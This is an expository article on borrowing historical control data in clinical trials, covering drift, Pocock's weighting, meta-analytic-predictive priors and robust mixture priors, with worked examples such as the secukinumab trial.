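# Borrowing from historical controls in clinical trials, and its use for evidence from earlier AI models

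## Why trials reuse earlier control groups, and what can go wrong

In medical statistics, borrowing from historical controls means letting data from earlier trials influence the estimate in a new one. Researchers compare patients who receive the new treatment partly with control patients in their own study and partly with historical controls, who received the standard treatment or a placebo in earlier trials. Borrowing can let a trial use fewer patients and less time and money. It can also make a useless treatment look good, so researchers must decide how much weight to give the old data. Anyone who has test results for one AI model and must judge its successor faces the same kind of question.

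A trial needs a control group because many patients get better or worse whatever treatment they receive. In the usual design, as the course text *Randomized controlled trials* describes it, investigators randomly assign some patients to the new treatment and others to standard care or a placebo. The second group is a concurrent control, meaning that investigators measure it in the same period and under the same protocol as the first. Matthews (2026) traces this design's "gold standard" reputation to the UK Medical Research Council's 1948 trial of streptomycin for tuberculosis, for which the statistician Austin Bradford Hill devised the random allocation.

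Random allocation leaves only chance differences between two groups. These differences tend to shrink as the trial grows, and statisticians can calculate how large they are likely to be. Other ways of choosing controls don't guarantee that the differences are due only to chance. *Bias in Treatment Assignment in Controlled Clinical Trials* sorted 145 papers on heart-attack treatment by how the investigators had formed their groups. It found a significant imbalance in at least one characteristic that predicts outcome in 14.0% of the papers where investigators had randomised blindly, compared with 58.1% of those where they had chosen controls non-randomly.

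### The case for reuse

Half the patients in an ordinary two-arm trial get the old treatment or a placebo, often to establish a response rate that several earlier trials have already measured. In *Applying Meta-Analytic-Predictive Priors with the R Bayesian Evidence Synthesis Tools*, Weber, Li and colleagues (2021) give the usual argument for reusing those earlier results, which is that a smaller control group makes the trial smaller and shorter and leaves fewer people without the new drug. Their example is a trial of secukinumab for ankylosing spondylitis, an inflammatory disease of the spine, that compared 24 patients on the drug with 6 on placebo. Six patients give a very imprecise estimate of a response rate, but eight earlier trials had already measured it in 513 placebo patients, of whom 127 responded.

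In rare diseases, the argument for reusing earlier controls is that a new trial may struggle to recruit enough patients. Van Rosmalen, Dejardin and colleagues explain in *Including historical data in the analysis of clinical trials* that acute myeloid leukaemia is uncommon enough that a trial may need several years and an international collaboration to fill. They use data from a Dutch-Belgian group that had run a series of such trials since the 1980s, each with its own control arm and all with similar control treatments. Rarity does not always prevent a randomised trial, though. Pocock's textbook *Clinical Trials* (1983) gives the example of Wilms' tumour, a rare childhood cancer for which a national effort in the United States managed one.

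### What happens when history replaces the control group

The crudest form of reuse drops the concurrent control group and compares newly treated patients with untreated patients from the past. According to a count in *The Clinical Trial*, 22% of the therapeutic trials that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published in 1974 relied on historical controls. By 1979 none did, and 57% were randomised.

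Pocock lists several ways a comparison with earlier patients can go wrong, most of which make the new treatment look better. No one selected the earlier patients to fit the new trial's entry criteria, and an investigator may unknowingly pick healthier patients for the new treatment. Investigators may find that a patient who did badly on the new drug broke the protocol and exclude that patient from the analysis, but no one checks the old records and removes patients in the same way. Patients in an experiment may also get closer attention than patients in routine care.

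Sacks and colleagues (1982) compared 50 randomised trials with 56 historically controlled trials of the same six therapies. The therapy beat the control in 44 of the 56 historically controlled trials (79%), but in 10 of the 50 randomised trials (20%). For each therapy, the treated patients fared about equally well in both kinds of trial, so the gap came largely from the historical control groups, which had done worse than the randomised ones.

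Careful selection of historical controls may not be enough, even when they come from a recent trial by the same organisation. In *Randomised clinical trials*, a letter to the *British Medical Journal*, Pocock (1977) examined the records of three American cancer research groups and found 19 instances in which a group had used the same treatment in two consecutive trials. If the earlier trial were a fair stand-in for the later one, the death rates within each pair should have differed only by chance. The changes ranged from −46% to +24%, and four were statistically significant, each with a P value below 0.02. Chance alone would produce about 0.4 such results in 19 comparisons (19 × 0.02), so sampling error is not a plausible explanation for all four. Testing Treatments' *Comparing apparently similar groups of patients* (2011), written for lay readers, suggests that the cause might be undetected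 differences between the patients, or unrecorded changes over time such as better nursing or infection control.

Drift is the statistical term for the true difference between the rate in the historical source and the rate in the new study. It can arise within a single trial. Pocock recounts a large American prostate cancer trial that found no difference in survival between placebo and oestrogen. When analysts compared placebo patients from the first two and a half years with oestrogen patients from the second two and a half years, oestrogen appeared to prolong life significantly. The protocol had not changed, but the early recruits included more old and frail men. The difference disappeared once the analysts adjusted for age and general condition.

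That adjustment worked because the trial had recorded the two characteristics that mattered. Pocock doubts that researchers can usually rely on this, because old records are often poor and some important factors go unrecognised. Adjusting for patient characteristics also can't correct for changes in the care patients receive.

### Pocock's compromise of 1976

This evidence counts against replacing randomised controls with historical ones, but it does not rule out using historical controls as a supplement. Pocock proposed this in a 1976 paper. He would keep a randomised control group but make it smaller than the treatment group, then include both kinds of control in the analysis and give the randomised ones more weight.

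The weight follows from treating drift as a random quantity. In the formal statement by van Rosmalen and colleagues, the difference between the current and the historical control outcome has a normal distribution with mean zero, so history is as likely to err upwards as downwards. Let *d* be the standard deviation of that distribution, *v* the variance of a single patient's outcome, *H* the number of historical controls and *N* the number of new patients. Pocock's best size for the randomised control group is then

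R = ½ × [ N − H / (1 + H·d²/v) ]

The fraction inside the brackets is the number of concurrent controls that the *H* historical patients are worth. With no drift, they are worth *H* concurrent controls. As *d* grows, this number falls towards zero, and it never exceeds v/d², however many historical patients there are.

That limit can be severe. For a response rate near 25%, *v* is 0.25 × 0.75, or 0.1875. If drift is typically 5 percentage points, 100 historical patients are worth about 43 concurrent ones, and a new trial of 100 patients needs 29 randomised controls instead of 50. If drift is typically 10 points, the same 100 historical patients are worth about 16 concurrent ones, and the trial needs 42 controls. With that much drift, even a million historical patients would be worth fewer than 19 concurrent ones.

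Pocock also reports a related calculation by Meier from 1975, which shows when it makes statistical sense to abandon randomised controls and give everyone the new treatment. It does so when the typical drift, d, is small enough that d² is less than 3v/N − v/H. The case for relying on historical controls is therefore stronger in smaller trials, which can tolerate more drift. With 100 historical controls and the same 25% response rate, the drift must be below about 11 points in a trial of 40 patients and below about 3 points in a trial of 200. In a trial of 300 or more, randomised controls are worth keeping however small the drift.

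The least reliable part of both calculations is *d*. One or two earlier trials aren't enough to estimate how much rates vary from trial to trial, so Pocock suggested that the researcher specify plausible values for this variation. The assumption that *d* has a mean of zero is also doubtful. In *Comparison of anticipated and actual control group outcomes in randomised trials*, Moroz, Wilson and colleagues (2014) compared the control outcomes that planners had anticipated with those that occurred, using 47 comparisons from childhood-cancer trials. The control group did better than expected in 34 of them and worse in 12. On average it did 3.8 points better, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.6 to 7.0. If the anticipated outcomes had been used in place of the actual control groups, the median benefit of the new treatments would have appeared to be 6.5 points instead of the 2.0 found in the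 randomised comparisons.

A planner's forecast is only a proxy for a real historical control group, but the difference is in the direction one would expect in a field where supportive care keeps improving. Adding 3.8 points to every old rate would not fix the problem, because the individual differences ranged from −23 to +34.

### Counting earlier patients as a prior

Most later borrowing methods are Bayesian. They express what is known about an unknown quantity as a probability distribution and revise it as data arrive. The distribution before the new data is the prior. The likelihood is the probability of the observed data under each possible value of the unknown quantity. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood and rescaling so that the total probability is one gives the posterior, the distribution after the new data.

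In the beta-binomial model, the response rate *p* has a Beta(a, b) prior, with a density proportional to p^(a−1) × (1−p)^(b−1) and a mean of a/(a + b). If *y* of *n* new patients respond, the likelihood is proportional to p^y × (1−p)^(n−y). Multiplying the prior by the likelihood adds the exponents, so the posterior is Beta(a + y, b + n − y).

In this model, the prior acts like extra patients, because *a* is added to the responders and *b* to the non-responders. Ji (2026), in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, calls the two parameters "pseudo-counts" and notes that statisticians often take their sum as the prior's effective sample size (ESS), the number of new patients the prior is equivalent to. The secukinumab trial used a Beta(11, 32) prior for its placebo arm, so its designers counted 513 earlier patients as 43.

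In an invented example, earlier research recorded 25 responders among 100 control patients, and a new trial has a control arm of 20. We consider two possible results for the new arm, 5 responders, which matches the historical rate of 25%, and 11 responders, which is 55%. The starting prior is Beta(1, 1), which treats every response rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely and carries as much weight as two patients. One extreme is to ignore the historical data and update this prior with only the 20 new patients. The other is to pool the data, giving each historical patient the same weight as a new one, so the prior becomes Beta(26, 76) before the new data arrive.

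| Treatment of the history | Posterior mean, 5 of 20 respond | Posterior mean, 11 of 20 respond |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | 6/22 = 0.273 | 12/22 = 0.545 |
| Pool it fully | 31/122 = 0.254 | 37/122 = 0.303 |

When the old and new controls agree, pooling hardly changes the estimate but cuts the posterior standard deviation from 0.093 to 0.039. This added precision is the reason for borrowing. When they disagree, pooling pulls the estimate from 0.545 down to 0.303, because there are 100 old patients and only 20 new ones, and the posterior is about as narrow as when they agree. Suppose that the true response rate among this trial's patients is 55% and that the new drug does nothing. About 55% of the treated patients will then respond, against an estimated control rate of 30%, and the drug will appear to help a quarter of those who take it.

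### Drift, conflict and discounting

Eleven responders out of 20 is a case of prior-data conflict, meaning new data that would be surprising if the prior were right. If the true rate were exactly 25%, a group of 20 would contain 11 or more responders about four times in a thousand. Conflict is visible in the data, but it doesn't establish drift, which concerns the true rates that nobody observes. Chance alone can produce a conflict when there is no drift.

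Drift that goes unnoticed is more troublesome in practice. With 20 control patients and a rate near 25%, the standard error of the observed rate is almost 10 points, so a drift of 10 points will often produce no visible conflict between the historical and current controls. A small control arm makes borrowing attractive, but it also makes it hard to check whether borrowing is safe.

In *Design and analysis of randomized clinical trials requiring prolonged observation*, published in the same year as Pocock's proposal, Peto and Pike described another way that conflict between past and current controls can be informative. They preferred to randomise in nearly all cases, with an exception for treatments that cure almost everyone who would previously have died. But they also recommended checking randomised results against past series. If a drug "wins" against randomised controls who fared much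 worse than such patients normally do, they thought the win was probably a fluke. On that view, discarding the historical data at the first disagreement also has a drawback, because it removes this check.

Pooling is right only if there is no drift. Most methods that stop short of pooling rest on a weaker assumption, called exchangeability. The studies' rates may differ, but before seeing results we have no reason to expect one study's rate to be higher than another's, so we can treat all the rates as draws from one population. A steady trend over time breaks this assumption, and van Rosmalen and colleagues acknowledge that their leukaemia trials have a natural order, by date. They had already excluded the two oldest trials. Survival in the remaining control arms did not differ significantly before they adjusted for age (P = 0.13), but it did afterwards (P = 0.035).

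Pocock drew up conditions that historical controls should meet, and reviewers still start from these. *Summarising salient information on historical controls* builds a checklist on them and concludes that full pooling is rarely suitable and that a single major difference between two studies can rule out the comparison. Discounting, an alternative to both pooling and discarding the historical data, gives them less than full weight. Static discounting fixes the weight in advance, while dynamic discounting lowers it as the new data disagree more with the old. According to *Minimizing control group allocation in randomized trials using dynamic borrowing*, a lung-cancer study, the amount borrowed dynamically also depends on the number and size of the historical studies, how much they differ from each other, and the size of the new control arm.

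A static weight is easy to state and audit, but the trial borrows just as much when the historical and current data conflict as when they agree. A dynamic weight can reduce borrowing when they conflict, but the disagreement has to be estimated from the same few patients. It limits the risk of false conclusions without removing it. *Bayesian Methods Incorporating Baseline Covariates for Borrowing Historical Control Data* points out that a design that gains power from outside data cannot strictly control the type I error rate, the probability of declaring an effect when there is none.

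In a real analysis from *Incorporating historical controls in clinical trials with longitudinal outcomes*, the estimated change over time was 0.521 from the new trial alone and 0.459 after full pooling, and every dynamic method gave an estimate between the two. In the invented trial, the corresponding range is only 0.254 to 0.273 when 5 patients respond, so the choice of method can't change the estimate much. When 11 respond, the range is 0.303 to 0.545.

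## The meta-analytic-predictive prior

Pocock left researchers to supply a plausible figure for drift, but they can estimate it roughly from several earlier trials. The spread among those trials' control rates suggests how far the next trial's rate may be from them. The meta-analytic-predictive (MAP) prior uses this spread. A statistician fits one model to all the historical control groups, predicts the control rate in a new trial, and uses the prediction as the prior. Neuenschwander and colleagues set out the method in *Summarizing historical information on controls in clinical trials* (2010), and the designers of the secukinumab trial used it to get their Beta(11, 32) prior.

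### From eight placebo groups to a prediction

The eight earlier trials in ankylosing spondylitis had between 20 and 139 placebo patients each. Placebo response rates ranged from 11.5% (9 of 78) to 37.3% (19 of 51). Some of that spread is chance, and some may reflect real differences between the trials. A hierarchical model separates the two by describing both how patients vary within a trial and how trials vary within a population.

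The meta-analytic-predictive prior works with log-odds instead of rates. The log-odds of a rate *p* is ln(p/(1−p)), so a rate of 25% has odds of 1 to 3 and log-odds of −1.10. A rate has to stay between 0 and 1, but log-odds can take any value, which suits a normal distribution. The version that Weber and colleagues fit to these trials has the following steps.

1. Within trial *j*, the number of responders among n_j patients has a binomial distribution with true rate p_j. This step accounts for chance.
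2. Across trials, the true log-odds θ_j come from a single normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation τ. The new trial's log-odds, θ*, comes from the same distribution. This is the exchangeability assumption written as an equation, and τ is the between-trial standard deviation.
3. Both μ and τ are unknown, so each needs a prior. For μ, Weber and colleagues use a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. For τ, which can't be negative, they use a half-normal distribution with scale 1, meaning the positive half of a normal curve centred on zero.
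4. A computer draws thousands of pairs of μ and τ from their posterior, given the eight trials. For each pair it draws a value of θ* and converts it back to a rate. The collected rates are the MAP prior.

The fitted τ has a posterior median of 0.35, with a 95% interval from 0.04 to 0.86. The predicted placebo rate for a ninth trial has a mean of 26.2% and a 95% interval from 11.8% to 46.6%. Pooling the 513 patients would have given 24.8%, with an interval from about 21% to 29%. The two central estimates are close, but the model's interval is more than four times as wide because the model predicts the rate in a new trial.

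### Why a joint analysis gives the same answer

Once the new trial's control results arrive, the statistician updates the MAP prior with them in the usual way. Alternatively, the statistician could build no prior at all, wait until the end, fit the hierarchical model once to the old and new control groups together, and read off the estimate for the new one. This is the meta-analytic-combined approach. It gives the same posterior, as Röver (2024), in *Prior distributions from meta-analytic predictions*, shows in one line:

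p(θ* | Y₁, …, Y_J, Y*) ∝ p(Y* | θ*) × p(θ* | Y₁, …, Y_J)

Here Y₁ to Y_J are the results of the *J* historical trials, and Y* those of the new one. The left side is the output of the joint analysis, and the right side contains the likelihood of the new data and the MAP prior. The equation holds because, once θ* is known, the historical results add no information about how the new patients will respond.

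Schmidli and Weber (2018), in *Use of historical data*, base the choice between the predictive and joint versions mostly on timing. Planners need the predictive version because the new data don't exist yet, while analysts at the end of the trial can use whichever is more convenient. The joint version is also easier to use with several new trials at once. Holzhauer and Weber, in *Robust borrowing in the meta-analytic combined approach*, apply the joint version to 54 trials of the diabetes drug rosiglitazone, together with the control groups of 64 other trials.

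The equivalence also explains how a prior fixed in advance can give historical data less weight when the new data conflict with them. In the joint analysis, the new control group is evidence about τ. If its rate is far from the historical rates, the estimated variation between trials increases and the historical groups have less influence. The MAP prior has the same effect because it averages over many possible values of τ, including large ones, and so puts more probability far from its centre than a normal distribution would.

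### Writing the prior into a protocol

What the computer produces is a long list of simulated rates, which nobody can print in a trial protocol. Statisticians therefore approximate it with a weighted sum of a few beta distributions, called a mixture. The software of Weber and colleagues fits mixtures with up to four components and picks among them with a criterion that rewards closeness of fit and penalises extra components. For the eight placebo groups it settles on two:

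0.64 × Beta(17.5, 52.8) + 0.36 × Beta(3.5, 8.7)

This line is short enough to specify before the first patient enrols, and anyone can check the later analysis against it. It is also easy to update, because each component updates as a single beta prior does and the weights shift towards the component that gave the observed data the higher probability.

We can apply this prior to the invented control arm of 20 patients from the previous section. The first, narrower component has a mean of 25% and counts as about 70 patients, while the second has a mean of 29% and counts as about 12. If 5 of the 20 patients respond, the weight on the narrow component rises from 0.64 to 0.72, and the estimated rate is 0.253. If 11 respond, that weight falls to 0.26 and the estimate is 0.415. A single Beta(11, 32) prior would have given 0.349 for the same 11 responders, because it has no second component to shift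 weight to and always counts the history as 43 patients.

The mixture gives the historical data only slightly less weight when the new data disagree with them. If a new arm has a response rate of 55%, the estimate is still only about 42%. Practitioners therefore usually add a vague component to the mixture.

### The ceiling on what history can be worth

The same model implies a limit on borrowing. The limit is easiest to derive for a normally distributed outcome, where σ is the standard deviation of one patient's outcome. Suppose that we know τ and that *J* historical trials had *n* control patients each.

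A trial's observed mean differs from μ for two reasons, sampling error with variance σ²/n and a true difference between trials with variance τ². Averaging the *J* trials therefore estimates μ with variance (τ² + σ²/n)/J. But the prior is for the new trial's own mean, which differs from μ by a further random amount with variance τ². The variances add:

prior variance = τ² + (τ² + σ²/n)/J

The mean of *m* new patients has variance σ²/m, so a prior with variance *V* is worth σ²/V patients. This gives

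ESS = σ² / [ τ² + (τ² + σ²/n)/J ]

Enrolling more patients in each historical trial shrinks the σ²/n term, and adding more trials shrinks everything after the first τ², but neither changes the first τ². The ESS therefore can't exceed σ²/τ², however much historical data there is. *Summarizing historical information on controls in clinical trials* calls this limit the prior maximum sample size.

For a response rate p, one patient's standard deviation on the log-odds scale is roughly 1/√(p(1−p)), or 2.31 when p is 25%. The last two columns below use 2.31 to show what each ratio would mean in practice.

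| τ/σ | Ceiling on the ESS | τ in log-odds, at a 25% rate | Range holding 95% of trials' true rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/16 | 256 | 0.14 | 20% to 31% |
| 1/8 | 64 | 0.29 | 16% to 37% |
| 1/4 | 16 | 0.58 | 10% to 51% |
| 1/2 | 4 | 1.15 | 3% to 76% |

Doubling τ cuts the prior's maximum effective sample size to a quarter. Even an unlimited number of seemingly similar trials, with true rates mostly between 16% and 37%, provides only as much information as 64 patients.

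With only one historical trial, the ceiling is half as high. Setting J = 1 in the formula gives a prior variance of σ²/n + 2τ². *Meta-analytic-predictive priors based on a single study* (Röver and Friede, 2025) derives the same result. However large the trial is, it can't be worth more than σ²/(2τ²) patients. This is Pocock's limit of v/d² in different symbols, since two trials that each vary around a common mean with variance τ² differ from each other with variance 2τ².

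Published examples show how much the similarity of the historical trials matters. Neuenschwander and colleagues estimated that 930 control patients from 11 fairly similar trials were worth about 90 patients, and that 363 from four less similar trials were worth about 20. Gsteiger, Neuenschwander and colleagues (2013) compared two sets of historical controls for trials in multiple sclerosis. A broad set of 1,936 patients from nine trials was worth about 45 patients. A more homogeneous set was worth more, about 63, even though it had only 412 patients from five trials.

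### The secukinumab trial

According to Schmidli and Weber, a traditional design for this trial would have put 24 patients on secukinumab and 24 on placebo. The actual trial, reported in *Anti-interleukin-17A monoclonal antibody secukinumab in treatment of ankylosing spondylitis* (Baeten, Baraliakos and colleagues, 2013), put 24 on the drug and only 6 on placebo. Alongside the Beta(11, 32) prior for placebo, it used a Beta(0.5, 1) prior for the drug, which carries as much information as 1.5 patients. The trial would count as a success if the posterior probability that the drug's response rate was higher than placebo's reached 95%.

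The published accounts disagree on two details. Baeten and colleagues report 533 historical patients, but the dataset that Weber and colleagues distribute has 513. Weber and colleagues also report that 15 of 24 patients responded to the drug, while the trial report gives 14 of 23 because it excludes one patient over a dosing error. The figures below use the trial report for the drug result and the dataset for the historical data.

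One of the six placebo patients responded. Updating the priors gives

- placebo: (11 + 1)/(43 + 6) = 12/49, or 24.5%
- secukinumab: (0.5 + 14)/(1.5 + 23) = 14.5/24.5, or 59.2%

The difference is 34.7 percentage points (95% interval 11.5 to 56.4), and the probability that the drug is better than placebo is 99.8%.

The trial would still have succeeded without the historical data, but only narrowly. With a uniform placebo prior and nothing else changed, the probability is 96.4%. Because the control group was so small, one more placebo response would have lowered that to 87%, and the trial would have failed. With the historical prior, the probability would have been over 99% even with that extra response.

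The prior supplied 43 of the 49 patients' worth of information about placebo. The other six were the trial's actual placebo patients, too few to provide much evidence against the prior. Three of them left before the week-6 assessment, and the protocol counted them as non-responders. Even if the true placebo response rate had been 50%, a group of six would have had one responder or none about 11% of the time. The observed 1 in 6 is compatible with the historical rate, but it is weak evidence that the historical rate applied.

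#### How 513 patients became 43

If the 513 patients had all come from one population with the same true rate, their data would have estimated that rate with a standard deviation of 1.9 percentage points. The Beta(11, 32) prior has a standard deviation of 6.6 points, which is about 3.5 times as large. Its variance is therefore about 12 times as large, so the prior carries about as much information as 513/12, or 43, patients from a single population.

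Most of the variance in the prediction comes from differences between trials. With τ at its median of 0.35, the variance on the log-odds scale is about 0.152, of which τ² contributes 0.123 and uncertainty about μ contributes the remaining 0.028 or so. One patient's variance at this response rate is about 5.4, so the prior's effective sample size (ESS) is roughly 5.4/0.152, or 35 patients. Unlimited trials of the same kind would remove only the uncertainty about μ. About four-fifths of the variance would remain, and the ESS would rise to no more than about 44.

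Weber and colleagues get nearly the same figure, 35.5, from their full analysis, which allows for uncertainty about τ. The trial's designers got 43. No single ESS is correct for a prior that is not a simple beta distribution, and *Predictively Consistent Prior Effective Sample Sizes* (2019) found that established methods can give surprisingly different answers for the same prior. It proposes the measure used to calculate the 35.5, which meets a basic consistency requirement that the expected ESS of the posterior after *N* new patients should equal the prior's ESS plus *N*. A simpler method, which finds the single beta distribution with the same mean and variance as the prior and adds its two parameters, gives about 25. Weber and colleagues call that method's results very conservative. A protocol that quotes an ESS should therefore name the method used to calculate it.

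### When there are too few trials to estimate τ

The calculation above fixed τ at 0.35, but eight trials are too few to estimate it that precisely. The upper limit on the ESS would be nearly 3,000 patients at the lower end of τ's 95% interval and 7 at the upper end. The model averages over this range of τ, and where the data fit small and large values about equally well, the prior for τ strongly affects how much weight each value gets.

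A single historical trial contains no information about variation between trials. Röver and Friede show that, with a flat prior on μ, the posterior for τ is then identical to its prior. The statistician's assumption about τ therefore determines how much even a very large trial can contribute.

They illustrate this with Alport syndrome, a rare inherited kidney disease. A randomised trial of the drug ramipril in children enrolled only 20 patients, but its planners had arranged to include observational data, which came from 70 patients. The model is the same, but the borrowed quantity is a treatment effect instead of a control rate. The effect is expressed as a hazard ratio, which compares how fast the disease progresses with and without the drug. The table shows how much information the 70 patients contribute under three half-normal priors for τ.

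| Scale of the half-normal prior | Median of τ | ESS of the 70 patients | Factor by which the new hazard ratio may plausibly differ from the old estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.17 | 45.7 | 3.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.34 | 26.6 | 5.6 |
| 1.0 | 0.67 | 12.8 | 24.0 |

Raising the scale from 0.5 to 1.0 halves the value of the historical data, and we can't determine from the 70 patients' data which scale is right. The published analysis used 0.5. The randomised trial alone estimated a hazard ratio of 0.51, with a 95% interval from 0.12 to 2.20. Adding the observational data gave an estimate of 0.52, with an interval from 0.19 to 1.39. The combined interval is two-thirds as wide on the log scale, a gain equivalent to about 24 more patients, but it still includes 1, the hazard ratio for no effect.

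The distribution's scale matters far more than its exact shape. Röver and Friede also tried six other shapes with the same median as the half-normal with scale 0.5. Some had much heavier tails, but the ESS stayed between 23 and 27.

We can translate each scale into a ceiling by setting τ to its prior median. For a control rate near 25%, a half-normal scale of 1.0 gives a ceiling of about 12 patients, and a scale of 0.5 gives about 47. These ceilings apply when there are many historical trials, and they halve when there is only one. With little history, choosing a scale of 1.0 amounts to a strong assumption that old controls are worth very little, so it is not a neutral default.

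More patients in a single earlier trial don't help much. Röver and Friede's other example is the planned analysis of the heart-failure trial SPIRIT-HF, which might borrow from an earlier trial of the same drug with 3,445 patients. Even under the optimistic scale of 0.25, those patients count as only 399, because the earlier trial's sampling error contributes 0.006 to the prior's variance, while the allowance for differences between the two trials contributes 0.125. The earlier trial's 95% interval for the hazard ratio was 0.77 to 1.04, which widens to 0.41 to 1.95 in the prior for the new trial.

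More trials reduce this dependence slowly. Neuenschwander and colleagues estimated an ESS of about 90 for 930 patients from 11 trials. Röver re-analysed the same patients and got 153, a difference that comes from modelling choices. His 95% interval for τ ran from 0.00 to 0.44, so even 11 trials were compatible with no variation between trials. Weber and colleagues consider the prior for τ crucial when there are fewer than five trials.

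Evidence from other diseases can make the choice of prior for τ less arbitrary. Röver describes a method that collects many past meta-analyses, estimates how τ varied among them, and uses the resulting prediction for a new analysis as its prior for τ. This applies the MAP idea to meta-analyses instead of trials, and similarly assumes that the new set of trials is no more varied than the earlier sets. Where no such collection exists, the analyst can still repeat the calculation with two or three scales for the prior and report how much the result changes.

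## Robust mixture priors

On its own, the MAP prior loses little of its influence when the new controls disagree with the old ones. A remedy comes from Schmidli, Gsteiger and colleagues (2014), in *Robust meta-analytic-predictive priors in clinical trials with historical control information*, who add one more component to the prior, spread so widely that it carries almost no information about the control rate:

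prior(p) = w × H(p) + (1 − w) × V(p)

Here H is the historical prior, V is the vague component, and *w* is a number between 0 and 1 that the statistician chooses. H may be a MAP prior or a single beta distribution from one earlier study. Holzhauer and Weber call this robust version of the MAP prior the de facto standard.

Menssen, Kneuer and colleagues (2026) interpret the two components as competing models in *Including historical control data in simultaneous inference for pre-clinical multi-arm studies*, a paper on animal tests for carcinogenicity. Under one model, the old controls are relevant to the new study, and under the other we should ignore them completely. On this reading, *w* is the probability of the first model before the new results arrive, and 1 − *w* measures scepticism about the historical data. A *w* of 0.8 therefore means an 80% chance that the full historical prior applies,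 not that each old patient counts as 0.8 of a new one.

### How the new data change the weight

Multiplying this mixture by the likelihood L(p) gives two terms, w × H(p) × L(p) and (1 − w) × V(p) × L(p). The product H(p) × L(p) is the posterior we would have obtained from H alone, multiplied by a constant, m_H. That constant is the average of the likelihood over H, or in other words the probability that H gave to the observed data before anyone had seen them. The same holds for V, with a constant m_V. After rescaling so that the weights add up to one, the posterior is a mixture of the two separate posteriors, and the historical one has weight

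w′ = w × m_H / [ w × m_H + (1 − w) × m_V ]

So each component's weight is multiplied by the probability it gave to the data, and the weights are then rescaled. For a Beta(a, b) component and *y* responders among *n* patients, that probability is

m = C(n, y) × B(a + y, b + n − y) / B(a, b)

where C(n, y) is the number of ways to choose *y* patients from *n*, and B is the beta function, the constant that makes a beta density integrate to one.

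In the invented trial, H is Beta(26, 76), from the 25 responders among 100 historical patients. We take Beta(1, 1) as the vague component and set *w* to 0.8. The vague component makes all 21 possible results, from 0 to 20 responders, equally likely, so m_V is 1/21, or 0.048. If 5 of the 20 patients respond, m_H is 0.185 and the historical weight is 0.8 × 0.185 / (0.8 × 0.185 + 0.2 × 0.048), or 0.94. If 11 respond, m_H is 0.0063 and the weight falls to 0.34.

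| Responders among 20 | Probability under Beta(26, 76) | Historical weight afterwards | Estimated rate | Estimate with history ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.185 | 0.94 | 0.255 | 0.273 |
| 7 | 0.114 | 0.91 | 0.279 | 0.364 |
| 9 | 0.036 | 0.75 | 0.328 | 0.455 |
| 11 | 0.0063 | 0.34 | 0.462 | 0.545 |
| 13 | 0.0006 | 0.05 | 0.622 | 0.636 |

With 11 responders, full pooling would have given 0.303, so the vague component removes about two-thirds of the error that pooling could cause. With 5 responders, the vague component loses almost none of the benefit of pooling.

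The results are less reassuring in the middle of the table, where the historical data shift the estimate most, by about 13 percentage points when 9 of the 20 patients respond. That rate of 45% is well above 25%, but in such a small trial it is not surprising enough to shift much weight to the vague component. Holzhauer and Weber also identify moderate conflict as the weakness of the robust MAP prior. They describe an alternative that adds a term for a systematic difference between old and new trials to the hierarchical model. The prior for that difference has a sharp peak at zero and long tails, so the model borrows heavily unless the data indicate a real difference. They report that this alternative does better under moderate conflict, but their rosiglitazone example can't confirm this because all the analyses led to much the same conclusion.

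Schmidli and colleagues suggest that if an interim analysis shows that the new controls disagree with the historical ones, an adaptive trial can also change its randomisation ratio to enrol more control patients.

### Posteriors with two peaks

A mixture can also produce a posterior that is hard to summarise. After 11 responses out of 20, the posterior in our example has one peak at a rate of 30%, from the historical component, and another at 55%, from the vague one. Near 40%, the density drops to about half the height of the lower peak. The posterior mean of 46.2% lies between the peaks because it averages two explanations of the data, and it describes neither well.

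The central 95% interval runs from about 24% to 73%. Without the historical data, it would run from about 34% to 74%, so borrowing has made the interval wider here. The extra width fairly reflects the uncertainty about whether the old data apply, but a reader who sees only the interval can't tell that rates near 40% are less plausible than rates on either side. The shortest set of values that holds 80% of the probability would be two separate intervals.

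Weru, Kopp-Schneider and colleagues (2024), in *Information borrowing in Bayesian clinical trials*, measure how separated the posterior's two peaks are by dividing the height of each peak by the height of the trough and taking the smaller ratio. They treat a ratio above two as indicating strong separation, which they regard as a sign that the conflict between the historical and new data remains unresolved. The ratio in our example is almost exactly two. In their simulations, two peaks were less common when *w* was small and when the new sample was large compared with the historical one. A plot of the posterior makes the separation easy to see, so a report should include one whenever the historical and new data disagree.

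### Why the spread of the vague component matters

With *w* fixed, making the vague component as vague as possible has the opposite effect to the one intended. Suppose we replace Beta(1, 1), which counts as two patients, with Beta(0.01, 0.01), which counts as a fiftieth of one. The new distribution puts nearly all its probability on rates very close to 0% or 100%, so it gives more than 95% of its probability to results of 0 or 20 responders. It gives 11 responders a probability of only 0.001, less than a sixth of what the historical prior gives.

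With *w* still at 0.8, the historical weight after 11 responses therefore rises to 0.96, and the estimate is 0.313, almost the same as full pooling. The historical prior fitted the data badly, but the vague component fitted them even worse. Statisticians call this Lindley's paradox. With a normally distributed outcome, it happens because the curve of a very wide prior is low everywhere, so the prior gives little probability to any one result.

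The usual precaution with normal outcomes is a unit-information prior, a vague component that carries as much information as one patient. Ratta, Saint-Hilary and colleagues (2026), in *On the interplay between prior weight and variance of the robustification component*, argue that this precaution is unnecessary if the statistician chooses *w* and the spread together. A wider vague component gives less probability to the observed data, which a smaller *w* can offset. In our example, a *w* of 0.1 with Beta(0.01, 0.01) behaves much like a *w* of 0.8 with Beta(1, 1). The historical weight becomes 0.94 after 5 responses and 0.41 after 11.

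For normal outcomes, Ratta and colleagues summarise the pair in one number, the borrowing strength, which is the odds in favour of the historical component when the new control mean exactly matches the old one. Let *R* be the standard deviation of the results expected under the vague component divided by the standard deviation under the historical one. When *R* is large, the borrowing strength is

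w/(1 − w) × R

The paper's printed formula divides by *R*, but its figures follow only from multiplying by *R*. Different pairs with the same borrowing strength give nearly the same historical weight for any result.

The test case is a hypothetical trial with 150 treated patients, 50 controls and a historical prior worth 100 patients. All the borrowing designs in the table have a borrowing strength of 5.83. Drift is in units of one patient's standard deviation.

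| w | Patients the vague component is worth | Highest type I error rate, drift up to 5 | Type I error rate at a drift of 50 | Power with no drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No borrowing | – | 5.0% | 5.0% | 60.0% |
| 0.500 | 1 | 16.8% | 99.1% | 80.3% |
| 0.263 | 1/8 | 16.6% | 12.8% | 80.2% |
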